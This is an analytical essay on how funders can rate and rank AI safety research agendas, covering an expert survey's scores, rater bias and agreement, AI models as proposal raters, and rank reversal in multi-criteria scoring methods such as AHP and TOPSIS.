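| Evaluations for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
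| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

The areas are much narrower than the agendas a funder would compare, but many of them can be matched to one.

| Agenda | Closest areas in the survey | Promise | Importance raters per area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 3 | 19.1 to 20.2 | 3 to 4 |
| Multi-agent safety | 5 | 16.6 to 18.4 | 6 to 7 |
| Interpretability | 4 | 10.9 to 17.5 | 7 to 8 |
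| Scalable oversight | 5 | 8.7 to 14.4 | 9 to 10 |
| Alignment theory | 6 | 8.0 to 13.1 | 10 to 12 |

For funders with less than $10 million to spend over two years, O'Brien and colleagues recommend independent dangerous-capability evaluations, multi-agent testbeds and scalable oversight tools. The ratings support the first two but give little support to scalable oversight, unless the term is meant to include monitoring agents. Debate, in which models criticize each other's reasoning in front of a human judge, ranked highest in the survey's scalable oversight category but 32nd overall.

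The tractability question has an advantage over the ITN version because it asks about a fixed extra sum, so a careful rater has to consider how much money the area already receives. A funder who multiplied these scores by a neglectedness rating would therefore count neglectedness twice.

The importance question works less well because it measures how strongly a rater agrees that the reduction in risk would be significant, rather than how large the reduction would be. A rater who thinks an area could prevent human extinction and one who thinks it could prevent a $20 billion power failure can both answer 5.

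### Three or four raters per area

Only three people rated the importance of the top area, and all three gave it a 5. If one of them had given it a 4, its average importance would have been 4.67 and its promise 19.83, which would have put it third. If one had given it a 3, it would have been sixth.

Six of the top ten areas had four importance raters or fewer, as did 29 of all 76 areas. Suppose that answers about an area have a variance of 1, which is well within the range the survey found. With four raters, each average then has a standard error of 0.5. If the errors on the two scales are independent, the promise score of an area that averages 4.25 on both has a standard error of about 3 points, which is the difference between ninth place and 28th.

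Small groups also produce more extreme averages than large ones. The top two areas and the bottom three each had three importance raters. A funder should therefore expect some of the top-ranked areas to be there by luck, which is one form of the optimizer's curse.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because two or fewer people had rated their importance or tractability, so an area's absence from the ranking is not evidence against it. The dropped areas included every area under fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy and the safety of systems other than language models. They also included four of the seven areas on how models learn, reason and scale, as well as evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research.

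The list of the 15 most promising areas also contains a mistake. Every area on it is supposed to average at least 4 on both scales, but two average 3.86 and 3.50 on tractability. The areas ranked 16th and 19th meet the standard but were left out.

I would trust the ratings most where many people answered and mostly agreed.

Sixteen experts rated the detection of hidden or previously unmeasured abilities in models, more than rated any other area. This area ranked sixth and had the lowest combined variance, 0.29. The other four areas with the strongest agreement were multi-agent security, validating interpretability methods, evaluation methodology and the monitoring of agents.

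Raters disagreed most about building AI systems whose safety can be verified mathematically, which had a combined variance of 2.80 across 12 raters. The average importance rating was 3.92, but opinion may have been sharply split rather than mildly favorable. For example, seven 5s, two 4s, one 2 and two 1s would produce exactly the published average and variance for importance. A funder should treat this as a dispute between people who think the work is vital and people who think it is nearly useless, and should find out what they disagree about.

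Raters agreed about validating and applying interpretability methods, which ranked 13th, but disagreed sharply about analysing the features and circuits inside models, which ranked 60th. A single score for interpretability would have hidden this difference.

### Choosing what to rate, and for how long

The raters chose their own categories, and O'Brien and colleagues encouraged them to skip any they didn't know well. That was sensible, because uninformed ratings add noise. But the first people invited were mostly lead authors whose papers the team had used as examples of each area, so many raters were probably judging whether their own field should get another $10 million. All but one of the 53 raters gave at least one area a 4 or higher on both scales. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether people favoured their own work.

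Different people rated different areas. If evaluation researchers are generous with 5s and theorists are strict, evaluations will rank above theory even if both groups think equally well of their fields.

The two-year period counts against slow work, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge. Access control, which keeps unauthorized people away from a model, averaged 4.75 for importance but 2.75 for tractability and ranked 44th. If a longer period or a larger sum had raised its tractability to 4, it would have ranked sixth. Eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows even when its answers don't show it, averaged 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability.

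A low tractability rating could mean that the work will take ten years or that it will never succeed, and a funder would want to treat those cases differently. Asking experts to rate tractability over both two years and ten would separate them. The short period doesn't fully explain why alignment theory did badly, though, since its six areas also averaged only 2.9 to 3.9 on importance.

### Two earlier tables

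Individual researchers had published ratings before. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), Andrew Critch gave ten areas scores out of 10 for helpfulness, educational value and neglect. He called the scores entirely subjective and wrote that he had deferred to almost nobody. In *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside gave each problem one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability, briefly explained each rating and listed criticisms. Interpretability, or something close to it, appears in both tables and in the 2025 survey.

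| | Importance | Neglect | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch, "interpretability in ML" | 8 out of 10 | 6 out of 10 | not rated |
| Hendrycks and Woodside, "transparency" | 3 dots out of 3 | 1 dot out of 3 | 1 dot out of 3 |
| O'Brien and colleagues, four areas | 3.4 to 4.4 out of 5 | not rated | 3.2 to 4.0 out of 5 |

All three sources rate the area as fairly or very important, but their other ratings are hard to compare. Critch's neglect rating measured how far technical progress fell short of what was needed, while Hendrycks and Woodside considered the field's funding and the size of its community. These ratings can differ without conflicting, because a field with many researchers can still be far behind. On tractability, Hendrycks and Woodside complained that the area had repeatedly missed its own goals, whereas the 2025 raters predicted what another $10 million would buy.

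The label "interpretability" had also changed meaning. Critch preferred to call a system interpretable if its reasoning is already laid out in a form people can follow, and his examples include a set of rules for predicting strokes. Much of the later work instead tries to decode large models that nobody designed to be readable.

Critch gave multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems together, only 2 out of 10 for helpfulness because he expected companies to use it to deploy fleets of interacting machines. Yet he thought most of the existential risk from AI came from the complexity of multi-agent behaviour. Someone who saw only the label "multi-agent" and the score of 2 would conclude that he disagreed with the 2025 raters, who put multi-agent safety near the top.

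Eight of the first nine problems in Hendrycks and Woodside's post have the maximum three dots for importance, so importance hardly affects their order. People fill such lists with problems they already think matter, and a three-point scale leaves little room to show which matter most.

### Biases in expert judgement

*Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis* (Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, 2015) distinguishes errors in thinking from errors caused by wanting a particular result. Both can affect ratings of research agendas.

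Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first number one sees. In an experiment reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974), people watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. A rating form that displays last year's score or an agenda's current share of the budget gives raters a more plausible anchor than a wheel of fortune, so it will tend to preserve the funder's existing split.

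Experts can be overconfident when they estimate ranges. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) draws on more than 13,300 stock-market forecasts collected from senior finance executives over ten years. The executives gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return, but the ranges contained it only 36% of the time. The executives followed markets for a living and could see the results within a year. An alignment researcher estimating how much an agenda will reduce the risk of catastrophe gets no such feedback and has little reason to be better calibrated.

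The evidence on whether experts favour their own field is mixed. Danielle Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, studied nearly 100,000 grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Reviewers were too generous to applications close to their own work, but they were also better at judging the quality of those applications. On balance, the benefit of their expertise slightly outweighed the harm from their bias.

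In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) found the opposite bias: reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. They ran a grant competition at a medical school and randomly assigned 15 of 150 proposals to each of 142 reviewers. The reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals.

One possible explanation is that specialists notice more flaws but show favouritism only when they know whom they are helping or have a stake in the field's funding. If so, ratings of whole agendas will probably resemble Li's case more than Boudreau's. An interpretability researcher can be hard on a colleague's proposal and still want interpretability to have a larger budget. Ratings of individual proposals may have the reverse problem, because an agenda with strict reviewers will look worse than one with lenient reviewers.

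Boudreau and colleagues also found that reviewers marked down highly novel proposals. They measured novelty by how many of a proposal's pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in the published literature. Some of the penalty may have been deserved, since some combinations are rare because they don't work. But a funder that wants to try neglected approaches, as AE Studio recommends, should expect an ordinary panel to rate them below familiar work of the same quality. Asking separately how likely a project is to succeed and how much it would achieve if it did at least lets a rater record that a project is worth funding even though it will probably fail.

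### How often reviewers agree

Even if experts share no bias, their ratings may contain little information. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. On average, two reviewers' ratings of the same application were no closer than ratings of two different applications.

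This is less discouraging than it sounds, because the reviewers were comparing only good applications. All 25 had eventually won funding, 16 at the first attempt and nine after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) point out in *When zero may not be zero* that measured agreement can fall to zero when a study includes only the best applications, even if reviewers can tell good from bad across the full range. A funder who has already discarded the weak candidates faces the same narrow range, so its raters may be almost no help in ordering the shortlist, even if they were useful in making it.

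*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides the closest evidence from AI safety itself. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Each proposal was for work on scalable oversight, AI control (keeping a system safe even if it tries to cause harm) or model organisms (models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so they can study them). Four researchers scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it with a partner.

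Before discussion, researchers agreed about which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Baig and colleagues report that discussion and a filter for strong confidence together raised this to 68%. Without the filter, agreement with researchers outside the discussing pair fell from 53% to 49% after discussion. Among strongly confident ratings, it rose from 59% to 68%, but with only 76 comparisons before discussion and 65 after, the rise could easily be chance.

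The team also used a language model to classify the causes of disagreement in transcripts of the discussions. In about 37% of cases, someone had misread the proposal, found it confusing, didn't know the earlier work or was unsure how closely the proposal had to answer the question. Better preparation could fix much of that. In another 23%, researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as whether a technique would carry over to new situations. In 21%, they gave different weight to importance, tractability and novelty, or combined them differently. More reading won't settle disagreements about how to weigh the criteria, so a funder has to decide that for itself.

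These researchers had 90 minutes to judge 15 proposals, or six minutes each, followed by an hour of discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The objection is fair, and it applies equally to any funder that sends busy experts a long form. Raters might well agree more if they spent half a day on each candidate, which is feasible for five agendas but not for 135 proposals.

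### Using AI models as raters

AI models do not yet seem to be a good substitute for experts when a funder is short of expert time. Baig and colleagues tested models on 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other and was strongly confident after discussion. The team estimates that other researchers agree with these choices 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and almost all the others were statistically indistinguishable from chance.

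Baig and colleagues note that Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this task, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by as much as 25 percentage points. When both proposals answered the same question, models put too much weight on how directly each one answered it, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 did better on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, agreeing with the researchers 69% of the time. Its overall agreement rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer.

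The test measures agreement with a few researchers, who could be wrong. A model's ratings could differ from theirs and be right, but a funder would have no way to know. On this evidence, a funder might try using a model to check whether raters have misread a proposal, but shouldn't use it to decide which agenda to fund.

### Getting better ratings

The easiest improvement is to collect ratings before the experts discuss the agendas. Otherwise, the rest anchor on what the first or most senior speaker says. Discussion afterwards can help if the funder divides the raters into several groups. Navajas, Niella and colleagues asked 5,180 people general-knowledge questions, first individually and then in groups of five (*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*, 2018). The average of four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of thousands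 of individual answers.

A panel may agree on something that an equally qualified panel would have rejected. In a 2017 paper on the NIH experiment, Pier and colleagues reported that members of the same panel agreed more after discussion, while agreement between panels fell. Agreement between discussion pairs in *TASTE* also fell overall, which fits this pattern. With ten raters, a funder would learn more from two groups of five than from one group of ten.

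Raters should also give ranges. A range shows whether a score of 4 means "certainly about 4" or "anything from 1 to 5", but people make their ranges too narrow, as the finance executives did. The wording of the question can reduce this overconfidence. Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing overconfidence in the interval judgments of experts*, asked epidemiologists and ecologists for a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best guess, and then for their confidence that the truth lay in between. After adjustment to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth 68% of the time, which is still overconfident but much less so than usual.

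Calibration questions, whose answers the organizer knows or will soon learn, can identify the raters whose ranges deserve more weight. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies that used such questions and found that weighting experts by their performance usually predicted held-out answers better than weighting them equally. An alignment funder could ask what score the next model will get on a named test, or whether another group will reproduce a recent result. But skill at predicting next spring's test scores may have little to do with skill at judging whether alignment theory will matter in ten years. Calibration scores are therefore a reasonable basis for weighting ratings of tractability, which concern the next two years, but a weak basis for weighting ratings of importance.

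Pairwise comparison helps when some raters are stricter than others, because someone who never gives a 5 can still say which of two candidates is better. In *TASTE*, agreement was 83% when the same outside researcher had scored both proposals and 77% when the scores could come from different people, though the 83% covers only 50 of the 92 pairs. In *A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement*, Verhavert and colleagues (2019) reviewed 49 assessments, mostly of students' work, and found that each item needed 10 to 14 comparisons to reach a reliability of 0.70 and 26 to 37 to reach 0.90, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

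Five agendas make ten pairs, and each agenda appears in four of them. Three raters who judge every pair would give each agenda 12 comparisons, and seven to ten raters would give it 28 to 40. Open Philanthropy's 21 research areas would make 210 pairs, so the funder would need to divide them among the raters. Paying ten outside experts $2,000 each for a day's work would cost $20,000, or 0.04% of a $50 million budget. The funder therefore has little reason to settle for three raters, and can afford to include people from outside each agenda as well as specialists.

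Pairwise choices show only which candidate a rater prefers, but a funder dividing a budget also needs to know by how much. Raters can add a ratio, such as "this $5 million grant would do about twice as much good as that one", and a range for that ratio.

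## Combining the ratings and testing for rank reversal

After rating each candidate on several criteria, a funder has to combine the ratings into one score, usually by adding or multiplying them. Either method can produce a misleading ranking even if every rating is accurate.

### Ratings without a true zero

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's average importance by its average tractability. Multiplication requires a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so that 4 means twice as much as 2. Their five-point scale had no true zero. A rater who chose 1 strongly disagreed that an area would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm. That does not mean the rater expected a fifth of the benefit implied by a 5.

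Starting the scale at 1 was also arbitrary. Numbering the same five answers from 0 to 4 would have left everyone's opinion as it was, but it would have reversed the order of these two areas:

| | Importance | Tractability | Product, scale 1 to 5 | Product, scale 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language-model reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 | 10.00 |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 | 10.06 |

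Subtracting a point from both ratings lowers their product by their sum minus one. The product falls by 7.50 for language-model reasoning and 7.34 for evaluation methodology, and this difference of 0.16 is enough to reverse language-model reasoning's lead of 0.10. The change has little effect on the ranking as a whole. The top 11 areas keep their places, language-model reasoning falls from 12th to 14th, and access control falls from 44th to 48th. But a funder choosing between two areas with close scores would be relying on an arbitrary choice of where the rating scale starts.

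Addition avoids this problem, because subtracting a point from every rating lowers every total by two and so doesn't change the ranking. However, a ranking by sums depends on the size of each scale's units. Doubling every tractability rating would double every product without changing the ranking, but in a sum it would make tractability count twice as much.

Both methods start by averaging the ratings, which treats the five answers as equally far apart. Four raters who answer 5, 5, 3 and 3 have the same average as four who all answer 4. But if raters think of "strongly agree" as two steps above "agree", each 5 should count as a 6, and the first group's average rises to 4.5. A funder can avoid this problem by asking for a quantity with a true zero, such as how many times as much progress an extra $5 million would produce in one agenda as in another.

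### Adding or multiplying

Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them can change which candidate ranks higher. In the survey, access control ranks above explainability (giving people understandable reasons for a model's outputs) when the ratings are added, but below it when they are multiplied.

| | Importance | Tractability | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 4.75 | 2.75 | 7.50 | 13.06 |
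| Explainability | 4.00 | 3.43 | 7.43 | 13.71 |

In an unweighted sum, a point of importance always counts as much as a point of tractability, so access control's 0.75-point lead in importance outweighs its 0.68-point deficit in tractability. In a product, how much a point adds depends on the other rating. One more point of tractability would add 4.75 to access control's score, while one more point of importance would add 2.75.

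The UK Department for Communities and Local Government's *Multi-criteria analysis* (2009), a manual for government officials, recommends adding scores across criteria only if people can score the options on each criterion without knowing how they did on the others. For example, most diners can choose a main dish without seeing the wine list, but their choice of wine may depend on the dish. The department suggests using multiplication when an option does so badly on one criterion that nothing else can make up for it.

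Funders should multiply importance by tractability, since progress on a problem is worth little if solving it would do little good. O'Brien and colleagues therefore chose a sensible formula but applied it to an unsuitable scale. If a grant also has benefits that don't depend on the agenda succeeding, such as training researchers who later work on something else, the funder can estimate them in the same units as the main benefit and add them to it.

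Multiplying scores works badly when each criterion is scaled from 0 for the worst candidate on the list to 1 for the best. A candidate that is worst on one criterion gets a total score of zero, even though the 0 means only that it was the worst on the list, not that it was worthless. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, used this scale to compare seven scoring methods on an invented choice among eight suppliers. Five suppliers had multiplied scores of exactly zero, including one that scored 0 on one criterion but at least 0.74 on each of the other four.

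### Weights as exchange rates

The weights determine how much of one criterion makes up for a loss in another. If importance has 60% of the weight and tractability has 40%, one point of importance makes up for losing 1.5 points of tractability. Access control has a higher weighted sum than explainability only if importance has more than 47.5% of the weight, so a small shift from equal weights toward tractability would reverse their ranking.

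A criterion's weight should depend on how much the candidates differ on it. Committees often set weights by asking how important each criterion is, which is a bad question because it ignores those differences. Price matters to most people buying a car, but as the Department for Communities and Local Government points out, it should have little weight if the prices on the shortlist are all within £200 of each other. If the gap were £2,000, price might deserve much more weight.

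Swing weighting is better than asking how important each criterion is in general. Funders judge how much it is worth to go from the worst candidate to the best on one criterion, compared with doing the same on another. Suppose a funder is comparing an interpretability grant, which would train eight new researchers, with an evaluations grant, which would train ten. The two criteria are risk reduction and the number of researchers trained, and on each the better grant scores 100 and the other scores 0. When asked in general terms, the funder's committee says the two criteria are equally important. When asked about the actual differences between the grants, it says that two extra researchers are worth a tenth as much as the gap in risk reduction.

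| | Risk reduction | Researchers trained | Score with equal weights | Score with swing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability grant | 100 | 0 | 50 | 91 |
| Evaluations grant | 0 | 100 | 50 | 9 |

The score of 100 for training represents only two people, but equal weights make it count as much as the whole gap in risk reduction, so the two grants tie.

The department recommends that a group first find the criterion with the most valuable swing and give it a weight of 100. Each person then privately writes down a weight for another criterion relative to the first. The group looks at the spread, people with extreme answers explain them, and the decision-maker settles the weight after the discussion. If the group still disagrees, it can carry two sets of weights forward, since both may favour the same candidate.

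Swing weights are valid only for the range people had in mind when setting them. If a third grant would train 40 people, a new 0-to-100 scale would cover 32 extra researchers instead of two, and a weight of a tenth would be far too small. The department solves this by keeping the old scale and letting the new grant score above 100. Here it would score 1,600, which looks odd but leaves the exchange rate unchanged.

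The ITN formula determines how its three factors trade off, so a funder needs to choose weights only when it uses arbitrary rating scales or adds other goals.

### How a third candidate reverses the first two

Much of the research on rank reversal concerns the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), a popular form of MCDA. Saaty, who invented AHP, describes it in *Rank from Comparisons and from Ratings in the Analytic Hierarchy/Network Processes*. Users compare the candidates in pairs on each criterion, from 1 for equal to 9 for extremely dominant. The method converts these comparisons into shares that add up to 1 for each criterion, multiplies the shares by the criteria's weights and adds the results for each candidate.

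In 1983, Valerie Belton and Tony Gear found a case in which this procedure went wrong. *An Infeasibility Condition for Rank Reversal in the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2025) reworks it in exact fractions. With three equally weighted criteria, option B led option A by 0.470 to 0.451. When Belton and Gear added an exact copy of B and kept every earlier comparison the same, A led B by 0.365 to 0.289.

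A smaller invented example shows the cause more clearly. A funder rates candidates A and B on importance and tractability, using a scale with a true zero. It divides each rating by the total for that criterion and averages each candidate's two shares. It then adds candidate C, which is worse than B on both criteria.

| | Importance | Tractability | Score without C | Score with C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
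| A | 8 | 2 | 0.476 | 0.399 | 16 |
| B | 4 | 5 | 0.524 | 0.381 | 20 |
| C | 1 | 4 | | 0.220 | 4 |

B leads at first. After C joins the list, A leads, although nobody has learned anything new about either.

Adding C changed the exchange rate between importance and tractability, because it raised the importance total only from 12 to 13 but the tractability total from 7 to 11. A point of tractability had been worth 12/7, or 1.71, points of importance, and was now worth 13/11, or 1.18. B is three points ahead on tractability and four behind on importance, so it needs a rate above 1.33 to win, and adding C made it lose.

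The products stay at 16 and 20 whatever agendas the funder adds. Dividing the ratings by their totals first doesn't change the products' order, because it divides both by the same number (84 without C and 143 with it).

*An Infeasibility Condition* also proves when reversal is impossible under the AHP's usual method. If B is at least as good as A on every criterion, no new option can put A ahead. If each is better on at least one criterion, some new option can reverse their order. Funders seldom need a score to choose between two agendas when one is better in every way, so the comparisons they most need help with are those that a new option can reverse.

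### The dispute over repairs

Belton and Gear proposed dividing each rating by the highest rating on its criterion instead of by the total. This works in the example because C doesn't change either maximum. B leads A by 0.75 to 0.70 with or without C. But adding a candidate D with an importance of 1 and a tractability of 10 doubles the highest tractability rating, and A then overtakes B by 0.60 to 0.50.

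Saaty and his colleague Luis Vargas published a counter-example to the repair. Belton and Gear replied that the two had misunderstood the repair, which requires the weights to change along with the scale. In the example, D has doubled the range that the tractability scale covers, so the weight on tractability should double relative to the weight on importance. B then leads again, by 0.50 to 0.47. The reply is correct here, but the repair works only if somebody remembers to adjust the weights every time the list changes.

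Saaty argues that some reversals are reasonable. A woman who slightly prefers one of two hats may buy the other if she finds that the shop has many copies of her favourite. If she were buying a computer, the copies wouldn't matter. Saaty concludes that the user should decide whether the number of copies counts, and that no general rule should forbid taking it into account.

His other example is a "phantom" car, which a company advertises but never builds. Buyers prefer a cheap car to an efficient one until they hear about the phantom, which is much more expensive and only slightly more efficient. The efficient car then looks like good value. Buyers may well behave this way, but Saaty's figures don't show a reversal. With his weights of 55% on cost and 45% on efficiency, the efficient car already leads the cheap one by 0.67 to 0.60 before the phantom is added.

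Critics answer that the choice between two options shouldn't depend on an irrelevant third. Mazurek and Calvo (2025), in *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, attribute this interpretation of the AHP's reversals to James Dyer. The Department for Communities and Local Government calls the reversals "alarming" and blames a failure to keep the weights consistent with the scales. A critic can accept the story about the hats by saying that copies should lower a hat's rating for exclusivity. Saaty objects that such a criterion makes the options depend on each other. But it does so only for people who care about exclusivity, whereas dividing by the total makes computers depend on each other too.

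Some researchers reject the idea that there is a correct order to preserve. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, attribute to José Figueira and Bernard Roy a "constructivist" view that MCDA helps people form preferences rather than uncover an existing ranking. This may be true for matters of taste. It is less convincing for a funder who wants to know which grant will do more good, since that question has an answer even if nobody can measure it. The good done by $5 million for multi-agent safety may depend on whether another agenda receives money, but it can't depend on whether the funder includes that agenda in the comparison.

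Raters can still learn from a new candidate. After reading a proposal for monitoring AI agents, for example, they might decide that interpretability is less necessary than they had thought. They should then change their rating of interpretability and write down why.

Saaty also offers a method called absolute measurement, which prevents reversal. Users set fixed values for levels of performance, then rate each option separately. In his example of choosing a city, excellent job prospects are worth 1.000, above-average ones 0.664 and average ones 0.306. Bethesda scores 0.650 overall and Pittsburgh 0.562, and adding another city changes neither score. Saaty thinks this method suits university admissions and military promotions, where fairness requires a stable order. It suits grantmaking for the same reason, and because the funder cares about results rather than relative standing.

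Keeping the standard fixed can change the winner as well as the order below it. In another of Saaty's examples, A and B are joined by option C, which is twice as efficient as the previous best. If the user resets the scale to make C the new standard, B wins with 0.354 to C's 0.342. If the user keeps the original standard and lets C score above it, C wins with 1.06 to A's 0.75 and B's 0.67.

### Reversal in other methods

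The same problem affects several other families of MCDA methods. TOPSIS ranks options by how close they are to an imaginary best option and how far they are from an imaginary worst one. It builds both from the best and worst scores on the list. *TOPSIS-RAD* (Costa, Lima and colleagues, 2026) traces TOPSIS's rank reversals to these two reference points and to how the method rescales the ratings, both of which can change when the list does.

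ELECTRE compares options in pairs. One option outranks another if enough of the weighted criteria support it and none counts too strongly against it. *Ranking Irregularities When Evaluating Alternatives by Using Some ELECTRE Methods* (Wang and Triantaphyllou, 2006) tested two versions by replacing a losing option with a worse one. A sound method should keep the same winner, but both versions sometimes changed it. One reversal came from a real choice among five sites for a wastewater treatment plant in Ireland. Researchers have also found reversals in PROMETHEE, which also compares options in pairs.

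Cabral and colleagues checked how common these problems are by reproducing 27 combinations of method and data from published examples. Slightly worsening the losing options left the winner unchanged in 96.3% of cases. In 14.8%, separate comparisons of each pair produced a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In 48.1%, the ranking assembled from those comparisons differed from the original ranking.

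This is somewhat reassuring for a funder that only wants to know which agenda comes first, but the test of the winner was mild. Cabral and colleagues worsened each option by no more than its gap to the next one down, and they didn't add or remove options in this test. A funder dividing a budget also cares about second, third and fourth place, and their results for those places are less reassuring.

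Changing the numbers assigned to judgements can also reverse a ranking. Mazurek and Calvo examined a NASA exercise in which astronauts compared 20 features of a planned space station in pairs. NASA counted "more important" as 2 and ranked the features with the AHP. For the first six features, trash removal ranked above a room table. When Mazurek and Calvo counted "more important" as 6 and left the astronauts' judgements unchanged, the table ranked above trash removal.

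Combining pairwise judgements with the geometric mean method avoids this. The method multiplies all of a candidate's comparison ratios and takes the nth root, where n is the number of candidates. Raising every judgement to the same power raises every score to that power, so the order can't change. In the NASA example, the method gave the table and trash removal equal scores whatever number stood for "more important".

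Wang and Triantaphyllou describe multiplicative methods as immune to most of the irregularities they discuss, but inconsistent pairwise judgements can still reverse a ranking. Suppose raters say that A is 1.5 times as good as B, A is twice as good as C, and B is nine times as good as C. A leads when only A and B are on the list, but adding C puts B ahead, with a geometric mean of 1.82 to A's 1.44. The raters have contradicted themselves, since their first and last answers imply that A is 13.5 times as good as C, not twice as good. A funder should show them the conflict and ask again.

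### Fixing the scale in advance

To prevent reversals that come from rescaling, a funder can fix the ends of each scale before it sees the list of candidates. If L and U are the lower and upper ends, a rating x becomes (x − L)/(U − L), which doesn't use any other candidate's rating. Edalatpanah proves that when the ends don't depend on the list, adding or removing a candidate leaves every other score unchanged.

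In the earlier example, a fixed scale of 0 to 10 with equal weights gives A a score of 0.50 and B a score of 0.45, and adding C doesn't change either. But multiplying the ratings still puts B ahead, so a stable order doesn't show that the funder has chosen the right formula. If importance and tractability multiply in reality, the weighted sum ranks A and B in the wrong order with or without C.

The fixed ends of a scale are hard to choose when nobody knows how good a candidate could be. Costa and colleagues raise the problem of a new option that falls outside the range, since moving the ends makes rank reversal possible again. Their own method caps each rating at a level the user considers good enough. That makes sense for buying equipment, but in research funding it would give a grant that might do ten times as much good as the target the same score as one that just met it. It is better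 to let an exceptional candidate score above the top of the scale, as the UK manual recommends.

### Which versions of ITN are exposed

ITN can be safe or exposed, depending on what raters do before they combine the factors.

| Version | Can a new candidate reverse two others? |
|---|---|
| Estimates in proper units, multiplied | No |
| 80,000 Hours' logarithmic scores, added | No |
| Ratings on a fixed 1-to-5 scale, added or multiplied | Not through the arithmetic |
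| Factors divided by the list's total or maximum, then added | Yes |
| Factors rescaled from the worst candidate to the best, then added | Yes |
| Places on each factor (first, second, third), added | Yes |
| Neglectedness as a share of the listed agendas' spending, added to other ratings | Yes |

Rank reversal cannot affect 80,000 Hours' scores because each score depends only on the figures for that problem. It cannot affect the survey's promise scores either, although their scale is unsuitable.

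Summing each candidate's places across the criteria can also change how two candidates compare when a third is included. In the example, A and B each come first on one criterion and second on the other, so they tie. When C is included, A drops to third on tractability and B wins. When the funder divided by totals, including C put A ahead instead.

Rating neglectedness by share of spending can cause rank reversal, which is easy to overlook because shares seem like plain facts. If interpretability has $80 million and multi-agent safety has $10 million, their shares of the total are 89% and 11%, a gap of 78 percentage points. Adding an agenda with $160 million reduces the shares to 32% and 4%, and the gap to 28 points. If the funder adds neglectedness to other ratings, including the third agenda cuts multi-agent safety's advantage on neglectedness by almost two-thirds, even though spending on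 the first two agendas hasn't changed.

Informal ratings can produce rank reversal even if the formula does not. Suppose a rater gives alignment theory 5 for importance and 2 for tractability, a product of 10, and gives scalable oversight 4 and 3, a product of 12. The funder then adds a plan to prove mathematically that an entire frontier model is safe. Theory looks less difficult by comparison, so the rater raises its tractability to 3. Theory now ranks above scalable oversight, 15 to 12.

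Saaty acknowledges that even separate ratings involve an indirect comparison, because people judge each option against an ideal formed from the options they know. Written descriptions of each rating level reduce this problem. A funder could define a tractability rating of 4 as "at least two groups would probably reproduce a useful result within two years". It could also have raters compare every candidate with the same past grant each year, even when no candidate is similar to it.

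### Testing a ranking

A funder can test a ranking of five candidates in a spreadsheet in an afternoon. It should remove each candidate in turn and recalculate the others' scores, then add a duplicate of each, as Belton and Gear did. It should also renumber any arbitrary scale, vary the weights, and combine the ratings both as a sum and as a product unless it has a clear reason to rule one out.

Finding the weights at which the order changes is more informative than testing a few values. In the supplier example, Edalatpanah used a new scoring formula and gave the first criterion 30% of the weight. The full ranking held only while that weight stayed between 27.0% and 31.3%. However, the same supplier came first at every weight from 5% to 60%, so a buyer could rely on the top choice without trusting the rest of the ranking.

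The table shows the results of several of these tests for five areas from the survey by O'Brien and colleagues. "Reasoning" means work on language-model reasoning, "evaluation" means evaluation methodology, and "control" means control mechanisms for untrusted models. Control averaged 4.00 for importance and 4.25 for tractability.

| Calculation | Order |
|---|---|
| Product, scale 1 to 5 | Reasoning, evaluation, control, explainability, access control |
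| Product, scale 0 to 4 | Evaluation, reasoning, control, explainability, access control |
| Sum, 50% or 60% of weight on importance | Reasoning, evaluation, control, access control, explainability |
| Sum, 40% of weight on importance | Evaluation, control, reasoning, explainability, access control |
| Shares of the total, equal weights | Reasoning, evaluation, control, explainability, access control |
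| Shares of the total, control removed | Evaluation, reasoning, explainability, access control |

When the funder uses shares, removing control, the third-ranked area, reverses the top two, but removing any other area does not change the order of the rest. If the funder instead multiplies ratings on a fixed scale, removing an area can never reorder the others.

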